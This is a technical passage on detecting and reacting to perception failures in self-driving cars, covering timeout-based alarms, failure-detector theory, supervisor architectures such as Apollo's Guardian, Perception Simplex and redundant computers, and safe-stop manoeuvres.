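The time budget sets the longest acceptable delay before an alarm, but too short a delay causes too many false alarms. Suppose a healthy module produces ten object lists per second and each has a 0.001 chance of being late. Over ten hours, about 360 of its 360,000 lists will be late. If the supervisor raises an alarm for every late list, it will raise about 360 false alarms in that time, or one every 100 seconds on average.

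If the supervisor waits for two late lists in a row before raising the alarm, and each delay is independent of the last, the chance of a false alarm is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The supervisor then raises an average of only 0.36 false alarms in ten hours. This seems well worth the extra 100 milliseconds of detection time, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

However, delays tend to come in runs, as do false alarms from monitors inside the network, because a crowded street or a hot processor slows the processing of many pictures in a row. Suppose one list in 1,000 is still late on average, but after a late list the next one is late half the time. The 360 late lists then form about 180 bursts. Half of these contain at least two late lists, so the supervisor raises about 90 false alarms instead of 0.36, or 250 times as many.

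Requiring more late lists in a row now helps much less, because each additional one only halves the number of alarms. Getting below one false alarm in ten hours takes nine late lists in a row, or 900 milliseconds, which is longer than the entire time budget in the 100 km/h example.

*Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports such bursts in Pony.ai's test cars, which were recorded for more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles of driving over three months. The lidar produced a frame every 100 milliseconds, and any frame that took longer than that to process counted as a timeout. Timeouts occurred either a few at a time or for more than 100 frames in a row, or at least ten seconds.

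One reason is that an unfinished frame delays the frames behind it. Once lidar processing exceeded 100 milliseconds, the response time of the whole system rose much more steeply. Obstacles that are close and densely packed also reflect more laser pulses, which creates more data to process. The longest delays typically occurred in heavy traffic and near-accidents. In one case, an SUV crossed a junction that the test car was about to enter. The test car recognised the SUV just in time to brake hard, and Zhao and colleagues write that slightly slower perception would have led to a collision.

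The computers in this study are several years old, so current delays are probably different. But unfinished work accumulates the same way on newer processors.

These results make an alarm about a long delay harder to dismiss as false. The module may be running correctly, but if its output comes too late to avoid the SUV, the car still needs to react. Engineers should therefore count an alarm as false only if the car could safely have waited for the output.

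Zhao and colleagues used a count of 100 consecutive timeouts to decide when to redistribute work between the CPU and the graphics processor. Such a high count avoids unnecessary changes, but it would be useless as a safety alarm. If each timeout lasted 100 milliseconds, the alarm would take ten seconds to trigger, and a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time.

A graduated response can ease the trade-off between detecting failures quickly and avoiding false alarms. The car could stop accelerating after one late list, brake gently after two, and make an emergency manoeuvre only after a longer gap. Mild reactions to false alarms do little harm, and if the failure is real, the car is already slowing down when the supervisor confirms it.

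### Slow processes and dead ones

The problem with the unbounded liveness property also arises in computer networks, where a process waiting for a message can't distinguish a crashed sender from a slow one unless the system has known limits on processing and transmission times.

Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg published the first formal specification of unreliable failure detectors in 1996. Such a detector keeps a list of processes it suspects have crashed, and it may suspect a working process by mistake. Chandra and Toueg proved that these detectors can still help computers agree on a decision. Their specification only required a detector to suspect a crashed process eventually, so a detector that waits an hour could satisfy it but would be useless in a car.

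Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, therefore added measures of speed and accuracy:

- **Detection time** runs from the crash until the detector suspects the process permanently.
- **Mistake recurrence time** runs from one false suspicion to the next. Its average determines the mistake rate.
- **Mistake duration** is how long the detector takes to correct a false suspicion.

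The share of time a detector is right can't replace these measures. Chen and colleagues compare two detectors that are each right 75% of the time. In every 16 time units, one has a single false suspicion lasting four units, and the other has four lasting one unit each. If every false suspicion starts an emergency stop, the second detector is much worse because it causes four times as many stops.

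They also identify a flaw in the common timeout that restarts a timer whenever a message arrives. Suppose a module sends a message every 100 milliseconds and the timer runs for 150. If one message takes 20 milliseconds to arrive, the next can take only 70 before the timer expires. If the first takes 100 milliseconds, the next can take 150. A fast message therefore makes a false alarm about the next one more likely. A slow message can delay a real alarm. If the module crashes right after sending a message that takes 200 milliseconds to arrive, that message restarts the timer, and the alarm comes 350 milliseconds after the crash.

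Chen and colleagues solve this by attaching the deadline to the time of sending. If the module sends message number i at time σᵢ, the detector checks at σᵢ + δ whether it has received that message or a newer one. If not, it suspects the module. For messages sent every η milliseconds, the detection time can never exceed

δ + η,

however long the last message took. Among all detectors with the same message rate and the same limit on detection time, this one has the highest probability of being right at a random moment. The version described here needs synchronised clocks. The age check on object lists works on the same principle, with the exposure time in place of the sending time.

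The average time between mistakes is η/p, where p is the probability that a new false suspicion begins at a given check. The table applies this to ten lists per second, assuming that one list in 1,000 goes missing and the rest arrive within 50 milliseconds. The last column uses the earlier assumption about bursts, that when one list goes missing, the next has an even chance of going missing too.

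| Wait (δ) | Longest detection time | Distance at 50 km/h | Time between false alarms, independent losses | Time between false alarms, bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 150 ms | 2.1 m | 100 seconds | 3 minutes |
| 150 ms | 250 ms | 3.5 m | 28 hours | 7 minutes |
| 250 ms | 350 ms | 4.9 m | 3 years | 13 minutes |

Waiting another 100 milliseconds before raising the alarm makes false alarms 1,000 times rarer if losses are independent, but only halves their frequency if losses come in bursts.

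Chen and colleagues state that their independence assumption holds only if messages are far enough apart. In their example, the detector has to notice a crash within 30 seconds and make at most one mistake a month on average. With 1% of messages lost and an average delay of 20 milliseconds, their method calls for one message about every ten seconds. A brief disturbance is unlikely to affect two messages that far apart, but it can easily affect several object lists that are only 100 milliseconds apart.

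Sotoma and Madeira (2003), in *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts*, drop this assumption. Their model counts consecutive lost messages and uses a different probability of another loss for each count. In simulations, it worked better than the original model when losses came in bursts and about equally well when they did not. To use this model in a car, engineers would have to measure how long the bursts last in heavy traffic as well as the average share of late lists.

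Chen and colleagues also suggest updating the detector's settings as conditions change. This suits an office network that is busy during the day and quiet at night. In a car it could be dangerous, because the detector would wait longer before raising the alarm in dense traffic, when delays grow and obstacles are close. Any such adjustment needs an upper limit set by the time budget.

Like the age check, this check has to run on a timer. *Maxwait* (2026) applies the idea to an automatic emergency braking program, which can then detect missing lidar or radar data within a fixed time. This works even if the whole network fails, as long as the program's own computer keeps working.

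### Reacting only to dangerous failures

Not every perception failure is dangerous. The car can keep driving if the module misses a parked vehicle far from the planned path, but it must react immediately if the module misses a pedestrian on that path. A task-aware trigger raises an alarm only if the failure makes the current manoeuvre dangerous. This could avoid many unnecessary stops, which are also risky.

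*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of the scene. The perceived scene contains what the perception module reported. The plausible scene is the perceived scene corrected with information about the failure, for example by adding a car that the radar detected and the camera missed. A prediction program generates many possible futures for each scene, and each future receives a risk score based on measures such as the time to a collision.

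If A is the score in the perceived scene and B the score in the plausible scene, the relative scenario risk is

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ).

This is the probability that the plausible scene exceeds the risk limit θ when the perceived scene does not. The limit adapts to the situation because the method sets θ so that a share p of the perceived futures stays below it. If another car cuts in closely and the module detects it correctly, the risk is high in both scenes, and a small error about a distant cyclist does not trigger an alarm.

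The method raises an alarm if R is above 0.9 with 90% confidence. With 1,000 sampled futures per scene and p = 0.95, about 94% of the plausible futures must exceed the limit. The alarm may therefore come only once danger is almost certain.

The researchers tested the method in 100 simulated scenarios with hand-designed failures, such as missed road users, nonexistent obstacles and wrong speeds. In 24 of them the car had a collision. They compared it with a worst-case method that assumes both vehicles steer towards a collision, and with one that estimates the probability of a collision directly. The published rates correspond to these counts:

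| Method | Collisions detected (of 24) | False alarms (in 76 harmless scenarios) | Average warning before collision | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk, p = 0.99 | 22 | 5 | 4.7 s | 0.29 s |
| Relative risk, p = 0.90 | 23 | 19 | 5.3 s | 0.29 s |
| Collision probability, threshold 0.90 | 23 | 67 | 6.5 s | 0.25 s |
| Worst case | 23 | 71 | 7.1 s | 0.01 s |

Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 avoided 14 false alarms but added one missed collision. The worst-case method detected almost every collision but raised an alarm in nearly every harmless scenario.

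The 90% confidence does not apply at the best setting, p = 0.99. With 1,000 samples, the statistical margin is almost four percentage points, so the formula requires a value that more than 100% of the futures stay below. Taken literally, it would never raise an alarm. The software presumably substitutes a value such as the highest sampled score. The test results still count as measurements, but a valid guarantee at this setting would take about 15,000 samples.

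Computing time is another problem, because the method took 0.29 seconds on a powerful desktop computer, more than a third of the budget in the 100 km/h example. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) replaces most of the calculation with a neural network called SPARQ. The network receives the perceived scene, the car's planned path, and the estimated position and speed of the road user that the module missed, and classifies the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical.

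SPARQ was trained on 1.5 million altered versions of recorded traffic scenes, typically with a nearby road user removed. A planner worked out paths for each altered scene, and a set of rules then scored those paths in the original scene, with collision avoidance as the most important rule.

SPARQ classified about 90% of the plans correctly. It recognised 92% of the safety-critical ones, and 72% of its safety-critical warnings were right. The most sensitive worst-case method recognised 99%, but only 30% of its warnings were right. SPARQ can assess about 256 plans in 24 milliseconds, so it can also suggest a safer path. It recommended changing lanes in one example and leaving the road in another, to get past a car that the module had missed.

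An 8% miss rate on safety-critical plans is high for a system that decides whether to brake. SPARQ may also perform worse in unfamiliar places or when other drivers behave differently, and Chakraborty and colleagues leave this to future work.

The main objection to both methods is that they require information about what the perception module missed. Antonante and colleagues created their plausible scenes by adding small random errors, typically about 20 centimetres in position, to the simulator's correct data. Chakraborty and colleagues gave SPARQ the state of the missing road user directly. The results therefore show how well the methods assess a known omission but not how well a car would discover one.

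A car can sometimes get this information from another sensor. If the camera module hangs but the radar still tracks the lorry ahead, a task-aware trigger can check whether the planned path is safe. If the module that combines all the sensors hangs and there is no other source of detected objects, the trigger has no plausible scene to check the path against. The supervisor then has to act when a time limit expires, and that limit assumes an obstacle could be just beyond the last area known to be clear.

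## Supervisor architectures

An alarm helps only if a working part of the car can take control. The cheapest design adds a guardian that can only stop the car. Other designs run a simple detector beside the neural network, compare several perception channels, or keep a second computer ready to drive.

### A guardian that only brakes

In Apollo, steering and brake commands pass through a module called Guardian before reaching the vehicle. *Guardian 安全守护模块*, a Chinese-language guide to the code, compares it to the fuse in an electrical circuit. Every 10 milliseconds, Guardian either forwards the latest command unchanged or replaces it with a command to stop. It relies on another module, Monitor, rather than checking perception itself.

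If perception stops sending object lists, the car comes to a stop as follows:

1. Monitor detects that the object list channel is no longer updating normally.
2. Monitor adds a safety-mode trigger time to its regular status message.
3. Guardian reads the message and stops forwarding commands. It releases the throttle, centres the steering and sets the brakes to 25%, which is a soft stop.
4. If Monitor also requests an emergency stop, Guardian sets the brakes to 50%.

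According to Apollo's documentation, engineers choose which channels Monitor watches, so the first step depends on their configuration. Monitor can also check whether a process is running, but this works like searching the operating system's process list, where a hung detector still appears.

Guardian also enters safety mode if it receives no status message from Monitor for 2.5 seconds. It therefore responds even if Monitor itself crashes, but the response is slow. If one fault stops both perception and Monitor, a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres before Guardian reacts.

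Once Guardian has taken over, the car can only brake in a straight line. That may be acceptable on a straight road but is dangerous on a bend. A car braking from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² needs 32 metres to stop. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, it would end up about five metres to the side of its intended path, which is more than the width of a lane.

The code has two further weaknesses. Guardian should brake harder if the ultrasonic sensors fail or detect an obstacle within 2.5 metres, but a temporary workaround makes it ignore these sensors, so only Monitor can trigger an emergency stop. Guardian is also off by default. A single line in the supplied configuration file turns it on, and without that line it forwards every command.

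Guardian may hide a failure. It stores the latest command and forwards it on its own timer, so if the control software hangs, the vehicle can keep receiving the same command 100 times a second until Monitor reports the fault.

Autoware handles emergencies in more stages. According to its documentation, a monitoring program reports an error if a channel times out or its message rate drops too far. The error then spreads through a dependency graph. In one Autoware example, a camera error makes perception unavailable, which makes the autonomous driving mode unavailable. A program called the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) handler then selects a way to stop. Autoware's *Node diagram* shows its emergency commands going to the vehicle command gate, which also receives the normal driving commands.

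Autoware's *Fail-safe* lists three manoeuvres: a comfortable stop, an emergency stop and pulling over to the side of the road. By default, the car can switch from a comfortable stop or pulling over to an emergency stop, but not back. Autoware's standard launch configuration leaves out pulling over. Some manoeuvres are modes of the normal planner and others are separate modules. The planner's modes are unavailable if it has failed, so the car needs at least one manoeuvre that runs independently of it.

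The MRM handler triggers an emergency stop if it receives no message about the available driving modes for more than half a second, according to Autoware's *mrm_handler*. At 50 km/h, the car travels seven metres in that time, a fifth of the distance it would travel during Guardian's timeout.

The two systems also differ in how they recover. Guardian checks the alarm in every cycle and returns control as soon as Monitor clears it. If a detector keeps hanging and recovering, the car could alternate between braking and accelerating. Autoware also allows a return to normal driving by default, but engineers can make the emergency state permanent. The handler's documentation also gives a limit of five seconds, after which the car does not return to normal driving by itself.

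Engineers need to check these settings in the version they run. Autoware's *system_error_monitor* describes an older program, no longer shown in the current node diagram, that has a heartbeat limit of one second. The defaults can also conflict. The MRM handler's own settings turn off the comfortable stop, but the standard launch configuration uses it.

### A simple detector beside the network

A brake-only guardian reacts to missing messages but cannot check whether an object list is correct. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, offers a way to do so. A complex controller operates the system as long as it keeps the system safe. If it doesn't, a simpler, verified controller takes over.

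*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to obstacle detection. Apollo's neural networks and planner drive the car and form the "mission layer". A "safety layer" runs a second detector, Depth Clustering, which uses geometry instead of a neural network to find obstacles in lidar data. It doesn't need to distinguish a lorry from a pedestrian, because the car must avoid both.

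A lidar has many lasers stacked vertically, so in each direction it measures a column of points that starts near the car and runs outwards. Depth Clustering calculates the slope from each point to the next. On flat ground the slope is zero. A change of more than 10 degrees means the laser has hit an obstacle.

This method is simple enough that one can prove it detects a vertical surface hit by two neighbouring beams. Let α be the slope from the last ground point to the lower hit. The slope between the two hits is 90 degrees, so the slope changes first by α and then by 90° − α. These changes add up to 90 degrees, so at least one is 45 degrees or more, far above the 10-degree threshold. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the detector finds it only if α exceeds 10 degrees.

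From this, Bansal and colleagues derive a detectability model, which gives the smallest height that the detector is certain to find at each distance. They simplify it to a straight line,

y ≥ ax + b,

where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the lidar. They extend the analysis to leaning surfaces, obstacles with a gap underneath, sloping ground and measurement noise.

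The model also yields a safe speed. If the detector is certain to find an obstacle early enough to leave a stopping distance D, the car can brake at a metres per second squared (a different a from the one above), and the computer needs L seconds to react, the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues assume strong braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 10 milliseconds and an obstacle 75 centimetres high, and calculate a speed of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 km/h. At that speed the car needs only about 21 metres to stop, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres.

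The assumed delay is optimistic, because the detector alone took up to 38 milliseconds in the paper's measurements and the brakes also need time to build up pressure. With a total delay of 0.35 seconds, the same formula gives about 55 km/h.

The override rule runs whenever either layer updates its list of obstacles. The safety layer checks each obstacle it has found that the mission layer has not reported. If the obstacle could collide with the car within the time the car needs to stop, the safety layer brakes the car and suspends the trip until the mission layer reports the obstacle or the danger has passed.

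This comparison could also reveal some frozen object lists. For example, if a lorry has braked, the two layers would disagree about its distance, and the safety layer can treat the lorry as missed. However, Bansal and colleagues assume that all data is fresh and no messages get lost, so a real car would still need the timing checks described earlier.

The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the main lidar and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the detector splitting a vehicle into several pieces. They concluded that the detector had missed none of the 7,565 obstacles.

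Even if all 7,565 cases were independent, finding no misses would show with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about one in 2,500. The evidence is weaker because many of the cases show the same vehicle in successive frames. The proof therefore matters more than the test, but it applies only under its stated conditions.

In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 metres per second from 10 to 100 metres away. In one setting, the object list sent to the safety layer omitted the vehicle. In another, the mission layer's software crashed at the start and the car braked immediately, which gave the best possible result for comparison. Below 17.71 metres per second, the two settings had identical outcomes. At higher speeds, the car collided more often in the first setting because the safety layer could not always detect the vehicle in time.

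The guarantee covers only obstacles that the network misses, and only if they are stationary or moving away. It does not cover a wrong lane, a misread traffic light or a lorry whose speed the network has estimated wrongly. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the network misses it, the safety layer brakes. Once the network detects the deer, the safety layer stops intervening, even if the car then hits it. Hitting the deer may be safer than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot compare those risks.

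Weather is the weakest point, because Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 100 metres would shrink to 10 metres in haze, which would lower the safe speed to about 44 km/h even with the short delay they optimistically assume. In dense fog the range would be one metre, less than the distance to the nearest point where the laser hits the ground, so their model no longer applies. The car must also recognise these conditions, a task they leave to other methods.

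A successor, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), is designed to reduce unnecessary braking. Its safety layer uses the network's lane detection to decide which obstacles matter, with a slightly higher overall risk if all the network's inputs fail. The safety layer still must not use the network's output to detect obstacles, and the paper proves that doing so would break the guarantee.

### Several channels that check each other

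A car whose only response to an alarm is to brake will make many unnecessary stops. If a car has several complete perception channels, it can switch off the faulty one and keep driving.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which several different neural networks process the sensor data in parallel, each producing its own object list. A program called the function monitor compares the lists, but only within a "safe zone" around the car, which it calculates from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. This avoids alarms about distant objects that only one sensor can detect.

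A majority of the networks must confirm each object in the zone. If one network's list differs too much in an object's class, distance or size, a voter excludes that network and the others continue to supply the planner.

A second program, the anomaly monitor, looks for scenes unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, a switch replaces all the neural networks with a simpler detector, which groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them by shape, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. The car can then continue with restrictions or stop, and a remote operator can step in if the car can't resolve the problem.

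The researchers tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. They attached a poster of a car to a box and placed the box on the road. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the function monitor raised an alarm and the ID.3 made an emergency stop.

In the other test, a person lay on the road in front of the car. The anomaly monitor's training data did not include this posture, so the monitor raised an alarm and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the perception network on a recording of the scene, the network recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows that the network can learn from a recorded scene, but not how well it handles other people in other postures.

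The tests did not include the switch to the simpler detector, which is the most important step for continuing to drive, and Aslam and colleagues have not yet validated it. The car had only two networks, so a majority vote could not settle a disagreement between them. The simpler detector could have trouble with the same scene, since a person lying down does not look like an upright cylinder, although the lidar points would still form a cluster.

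Voting can also exclude a correct channel. If two of three networks miss a pedestrian in a dark coat, the majority rule rejects the third network's detection. If one network's output freezes on an empty road, voting misses the fault until an object appears, because the lists all agree. The anomaly monitor is a neural network, so it can fail silently too.

BMW's Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 system, uses a related design, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). A "comfort channel" plans using combined data from all sensors. Other channels each calculate safety limits from a single sensor type. If the car violates the limits from at least two of these channels, it switches to a safe fallback trajectory. This prevents a single faulty sensor from causing an emergency stop, but the car also does not switch for a hazard that only one sensor type detects.

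Majority voting works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, but it works less well when three systems each place the lane somewhere different. For such cases, Mobileye, a maker of driver assistance and self-driving systems, proposes a scheme called Primary, Guardian and Fallback. The Primary and the Fallback are both complete driving systems that can plan a path, while the Guardian only checks the Primary's path. The car follows the Primary's path if the Guardian approves it and the Fallback's path otherwise.

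Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that this scheme is as reliable as a majority vote. If each system fails with probability ε and the failures are independent, the result is wrong in three cases:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian approves it anyway. The probability is ε².
- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian rejects it, but the Fallback is also wrong. The probability is ε²(1 − ε).
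- The Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects it by mistake and the Fallback is wrong. The probability is again ε²(1 − ε).

The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same error rate as a majority vote among three systems. If each system fails once in 1,000 cases, the combined system fails about three times in a million.

The result depends heavily on the systems failing independently. If one failure in ten affects all three at once, the combined system fails at least 100 times in a million, over 30 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. To keep failures separate, Mobileye develops one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses lidar and radar. Heavy snow could still impair both. A later section covers how to justify claims of independence.

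Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that besides achieving a low average failure rate, the developer must eliminate unreasonable risks and be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

A car with several channels may still have to stop when one of them fails. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compares architectures in seven tests with faults in the main channel. The most basic design switched to its fallback planner and stopped whenever its safety channel predicted a collision. Another used the more cautious of the channels' estimates of free space, so it could keep driving if the main channel missed or misplaced an object, but it still had to stop if the main planner produced an unsafe path. A third restricted the car's movements but had no second planner, so it could not find a way around a pedestrian the main system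 had not taken into account. To keep driving in the last two cases, a car needs a second planner that can do more than stop.

### A second computer in reserve

Comparing channels does not help if they all run on the same computer and it loses power. A standby computer can take over if it has access to the sensors, brakes and steering.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* describes BMW's fail-operational system, which has two channels that can each drive the car. The fallback channel has its own sensors and a single computer that plans the route ahead and controls the vehicle. Each channel diagnoses its own faults. The system has one normal mode and three fallback modes. If the primary brakes and steering still work, the fallback channel can use them instead of the backups, which have fewer functions.

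A computer in hot standby runs all the time and can take over almost immediately, while one in cold standby starts only after the main computer fails. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) examines both. In its hot standby design, a normal path provides comfort and full functionality and does not have to meet any ISO 26262 safety level. A simpler safety path with its own reduced perception and planning runs alongside it and meets the strictest level, ASIL D. In the cold standby design, a switch starts the fallback path when the main path fails.

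Cold standby saves power, but the computer takes time to become ready. Suppose the operating system and the graphics processor's software need five seconds to start. Loading 500 megabytes of network weights from storage at 500 megabytes per second then takes another second. If the perception software processes ten images a second and needs five to confirm an object, that adds half a second. In those 6.5 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 90 metres. In the earlier example with an obstacle 40 metres away, the car had to start braking within 1.5 seconds.

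A compromise is to keep the standby computer running with the network loaded but have it process only an occasional image. This eliminates most of the start-up time. When it takes over, the standby computer still needs several images to estimate how fast other road users are moving, unless the main computer has been sending it copies of its tracked objects. Those copies could contain the errors that made the main computer fail.

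Hot standby also lets the supervisor check continuously that the second computer works, whereas a cold standby computer may have been broken for weeks before anyone needs it. Engineers can reduce this risk by starting it before every trip and testing it with a stored picture.

The two computers also have to agree on which is in charge. If the connection between them breaks while both are working, each stops receiving the other's heartbeat and may treat the other as failed. If both then send steering commands, the car receives two conflicting sets. Kambe, Kurihara and colleagues propose an algorithm by which the computers in a redundant driving system elect a leader, so that all parts of the system treat the same device as active. With only two computers, neither can outvote the other, so a third device or a fixed priority in the brakes and steering has to determine which is in charge.

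A second computer gives little protection against a fault that affects both:

- **Power:** If both computers use the same supply, one short circuit can switch off both. A patent application that the European Patent Office's *REDUNDANT SYSTEM* (2023) records therefore gives a vehicle two separate power systems along with a main and a substitute driving controller.
- **Cooling:** If one pump cools both computers and fails, both can overheat and slow down at about the same time. Hot standby makes this worse because both produce heat.
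- **Software:** If both computers run the same program on the same sensor data, the picture that crashes the first can also crash the second.

The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, failed because of a software fault shared by its two identical navigation units, one active and one in hot standby. A number grew too large for the format in which the software tried to store it, and both units shut down within a fraction of a second. The rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off.

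Different software on the second computer reduces this risk but costs more to develop and test. Schorn (2021) describes fail-operational design as a trade-off between economic requirements and the need for redundancy and diversity. A small fallback that can only follow the lane and stop may be a reasonable compromise, since it needs less computing power and is easier to verify than a second complete driving system.

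### Who supervises the supervisor?

Each of these designs adds a part that can fail. Apollo's Guardian runs within the same communication framework as the modules it protects against, so a crash of the framework or the computer could stop them all. A voter can also be a single point of failure. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) describes a design in which three microcontrollers send their results to a fourth, which takes the majority decision. The vote protects against a fault in one of the three, but not against a fault in the fourth.

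A second supervisor that monitors the first can also fail. Engineers therefore try to make each supervisor simpler than the component it monitors, until the last is simple enough to verify thoroughly.

A separate chip with its own clock and power supply is a good start for a supervisor. Chip designers call such a protected area a safety island. A version of Autoware under development runs some of its components on an NXP real-time processor under Zephyr, a small operating system. Arm's *Message Converter* describes a demonstration in which the safety island runs the program that follows the planned trajectory, while the rest of Autoware runs on the main computer.

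If the main computer crashes, this arrangement could let the car follow the last good trajectory while braking, instead of centring the steering as Guardian does. On the 100-metre bend, the car could stay in its lane. It would still be driving without perception, so the safety island has to limit how long it follows an old trajectory. The two computers in Arm's demonstration also use different data formats, so a program has to convert messages between them, and that program can fail too.

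The main computer and the safety island can also send each other heartbeats. If the main computer stops, the island brings the car to a halt. If the island stops, perception still works, so the main computer can drive the car to a safe place to stop. It should not continue the trip, because the next fault might go unnoticed. The racing software *HALO* (2025) similarly stops the car if it loses a connection that provides one of its emergency stops.

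The vehicle platform, which includes the brake and steering controllers, is the last stage. It can apply the brakes if no valid command arrives within a set time, say 200 milliseconds. This works even if perception, the planner, the supervisor and the standby computer all stop together. The brake controller doesn't need to identify what has failed, so a short program that engineers can verify is enough.

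This last stage detects only missing commands, however, so it does not brake if a crashed computer's network interface keeps repeating the last command. As with object lists, the remedy is a counter that the control software increases with each new command. In Apollo, Guardian would have to pass on that counter unchanged.

Braking without perception is risky, particularly in a tunnel or in front of a lorry, so the platform should react later than the supervisor to let a better fallback take over first. If the supervisor and the standby computer together need up to 400 milliseconds to switch over, a platform timeout of 200 milliseconds would interrupt almost every handover, unless the old commands continue during the switch.

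### Checking an end-to-end network

Most of these designs compare object lists, but an end-to-end network may not produce an object list, because it turns sensor data directly into a planned path or steering and brake commands.

The supervisor can still check timing if each path the network outputs includes the exposure time of the images used to compute it. It can also still detect a frozen camera from the camera's image counter. Checking the content is harder because either a working or a failed network could output a straight path on an empty road, just as either could output an empty object list. The supervisor may not detect that the network has stopped responding to its input until an obstacle or a bend requires a different path.

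A supervisor can check the planned path itself. *SafetyNet* (2021) combines a learned planner with a rule-based layer that switches to a fallback path if the planned one would leave the road, hit something or require impossible steering. In simulation, this layer reduced collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but it made the car drive too passively 29.5% more often.

SafetyNet's rules require the positions and likely movements of other road users. An end-to-end network can output this information as an object list alongside its path, but both then depend on the same internal calculations. If these calculations miss a pedestrian, the list omits that pedestrian and the checker approves the path as if the road were empty. *Synergistic Simplex* prohibits using the network's output for obstacle detection, and the same rule applies here. The checker needs its own perception, preferably with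 a different type of sensor.

NVIDIA announced a design of this kind in January 2026 for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car with driver assistance. An end-to-end network does most of the driving, while a conventional system with separate stages runs in parallel and provides safety limits. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* describes the general principle as diversity and redundancy in computers, sensors and software. Neither source gives measured rates of missed or false alarms for the checker.

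Mobileye reverses the roles. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz write that their network also outputs control commands directly, but they treat this output as a redundant component with a comparatively high failure rate. The main system keeps perception, planning and control separate so that a Guardian can check each stage's output.

One argument against feeding all sensors into one large network comes from a simplified mathematical model. In this model, three sensors make independent errors with probability ε, and one sensor's data is much harder to interpret than the others'. If engineers train a separate network for each sensor and take a majority vote, the error rate falls to the order of ε². A single network trained on all the data has an error rate that stays at ε for a long time, because it learns to rely on an easy sensor and makes little progress with the difficult one.

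The model is artificial, and Mobileye competes with companies that use end-to-end networks, but merging all the sensor data in one network does make supervision harder. The supervisor can no longer compare what each sensor detected unless the car also processes each sensor's data separately.

### The four designs compared

The table assumes that timing checks supplement each design.

| Design | Added cost | Independence from the main network | Faults covered | Can the car continue driving? |
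|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake-only guardian | Low | Low on the same computer, higher on a separate chip | Crashes, hangs and late output | No, it can only stop |
| Simple lidar detector | Moderate, if the car already has a lidar | High for the software, but both may use the same lidar | Missed obstacles within the detector's proven limits | Only after the network detects the obstacle or the danger passes |
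| Several channels | High | Depends on how much the sensors, software and training data differ | Failures of one channel, including silent ones that cause a disagreement | Yes, if a working channel and planner remain |
| Standby computer | High | High against hardware faults if power and cooling are separate, low against shared software faults | Crashes, hangs and loss of a computer | Yes, often with reduced functions |

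## Bringing the vehicle to a safe state, and what stopping costs

Once a working part of the car has taken control, it has to choose a manoeuvre that suits the information it still has. The car can keep driving if it has lost one side camera, but can only brake if it has lost all its sensors.

### Four reactions

| Reaction | Information the car needs | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and continue | The lane, and a clear view ahead at least as long as the stopping distance | The remaining sensors may miss an object that the lost ones would have detected |
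| Pull over | A view ahead, to the side and behind, and a place to stop | A collision while changing lanes, or with an object on the hard shoulder |
| Stop in lane | The course of the lane over the stopping distance | A rear-end collision, blocked traffic |
| Brake at once | None, if the car holds its steering angle | As above, and the car may leave its lane or stop on a level crossing |

For the first reaction, the car's maximum speed depends on how far ahead its remaining sensors can reliably detect obstacles, as in Perception Simplex. If only a radar still works and its reliable range is 30 metres, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can drive at up to 49 km/h and still stop within that range. If the range is 15 metres, the limit is 33 km/h.

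To pull over safely, the car also needs to see behind it. If it takes five seconds to change lanes at 80 km/h, a vehicle approaching in the new lane at 120 km/h gains 56 metres on it in that time. A car that can't see that far back can't tell whether the gap is large enough.

The best place to stop also depends on the road. According to Kröger and Brettin, the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place, especially on a motorway. In towns the speed differences are smaller and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles. Andreas Reschka and Markus Maurer add that the stopped car must not block others, especially emergency vehicles, and that other drivers must be able to see it from far enough away.

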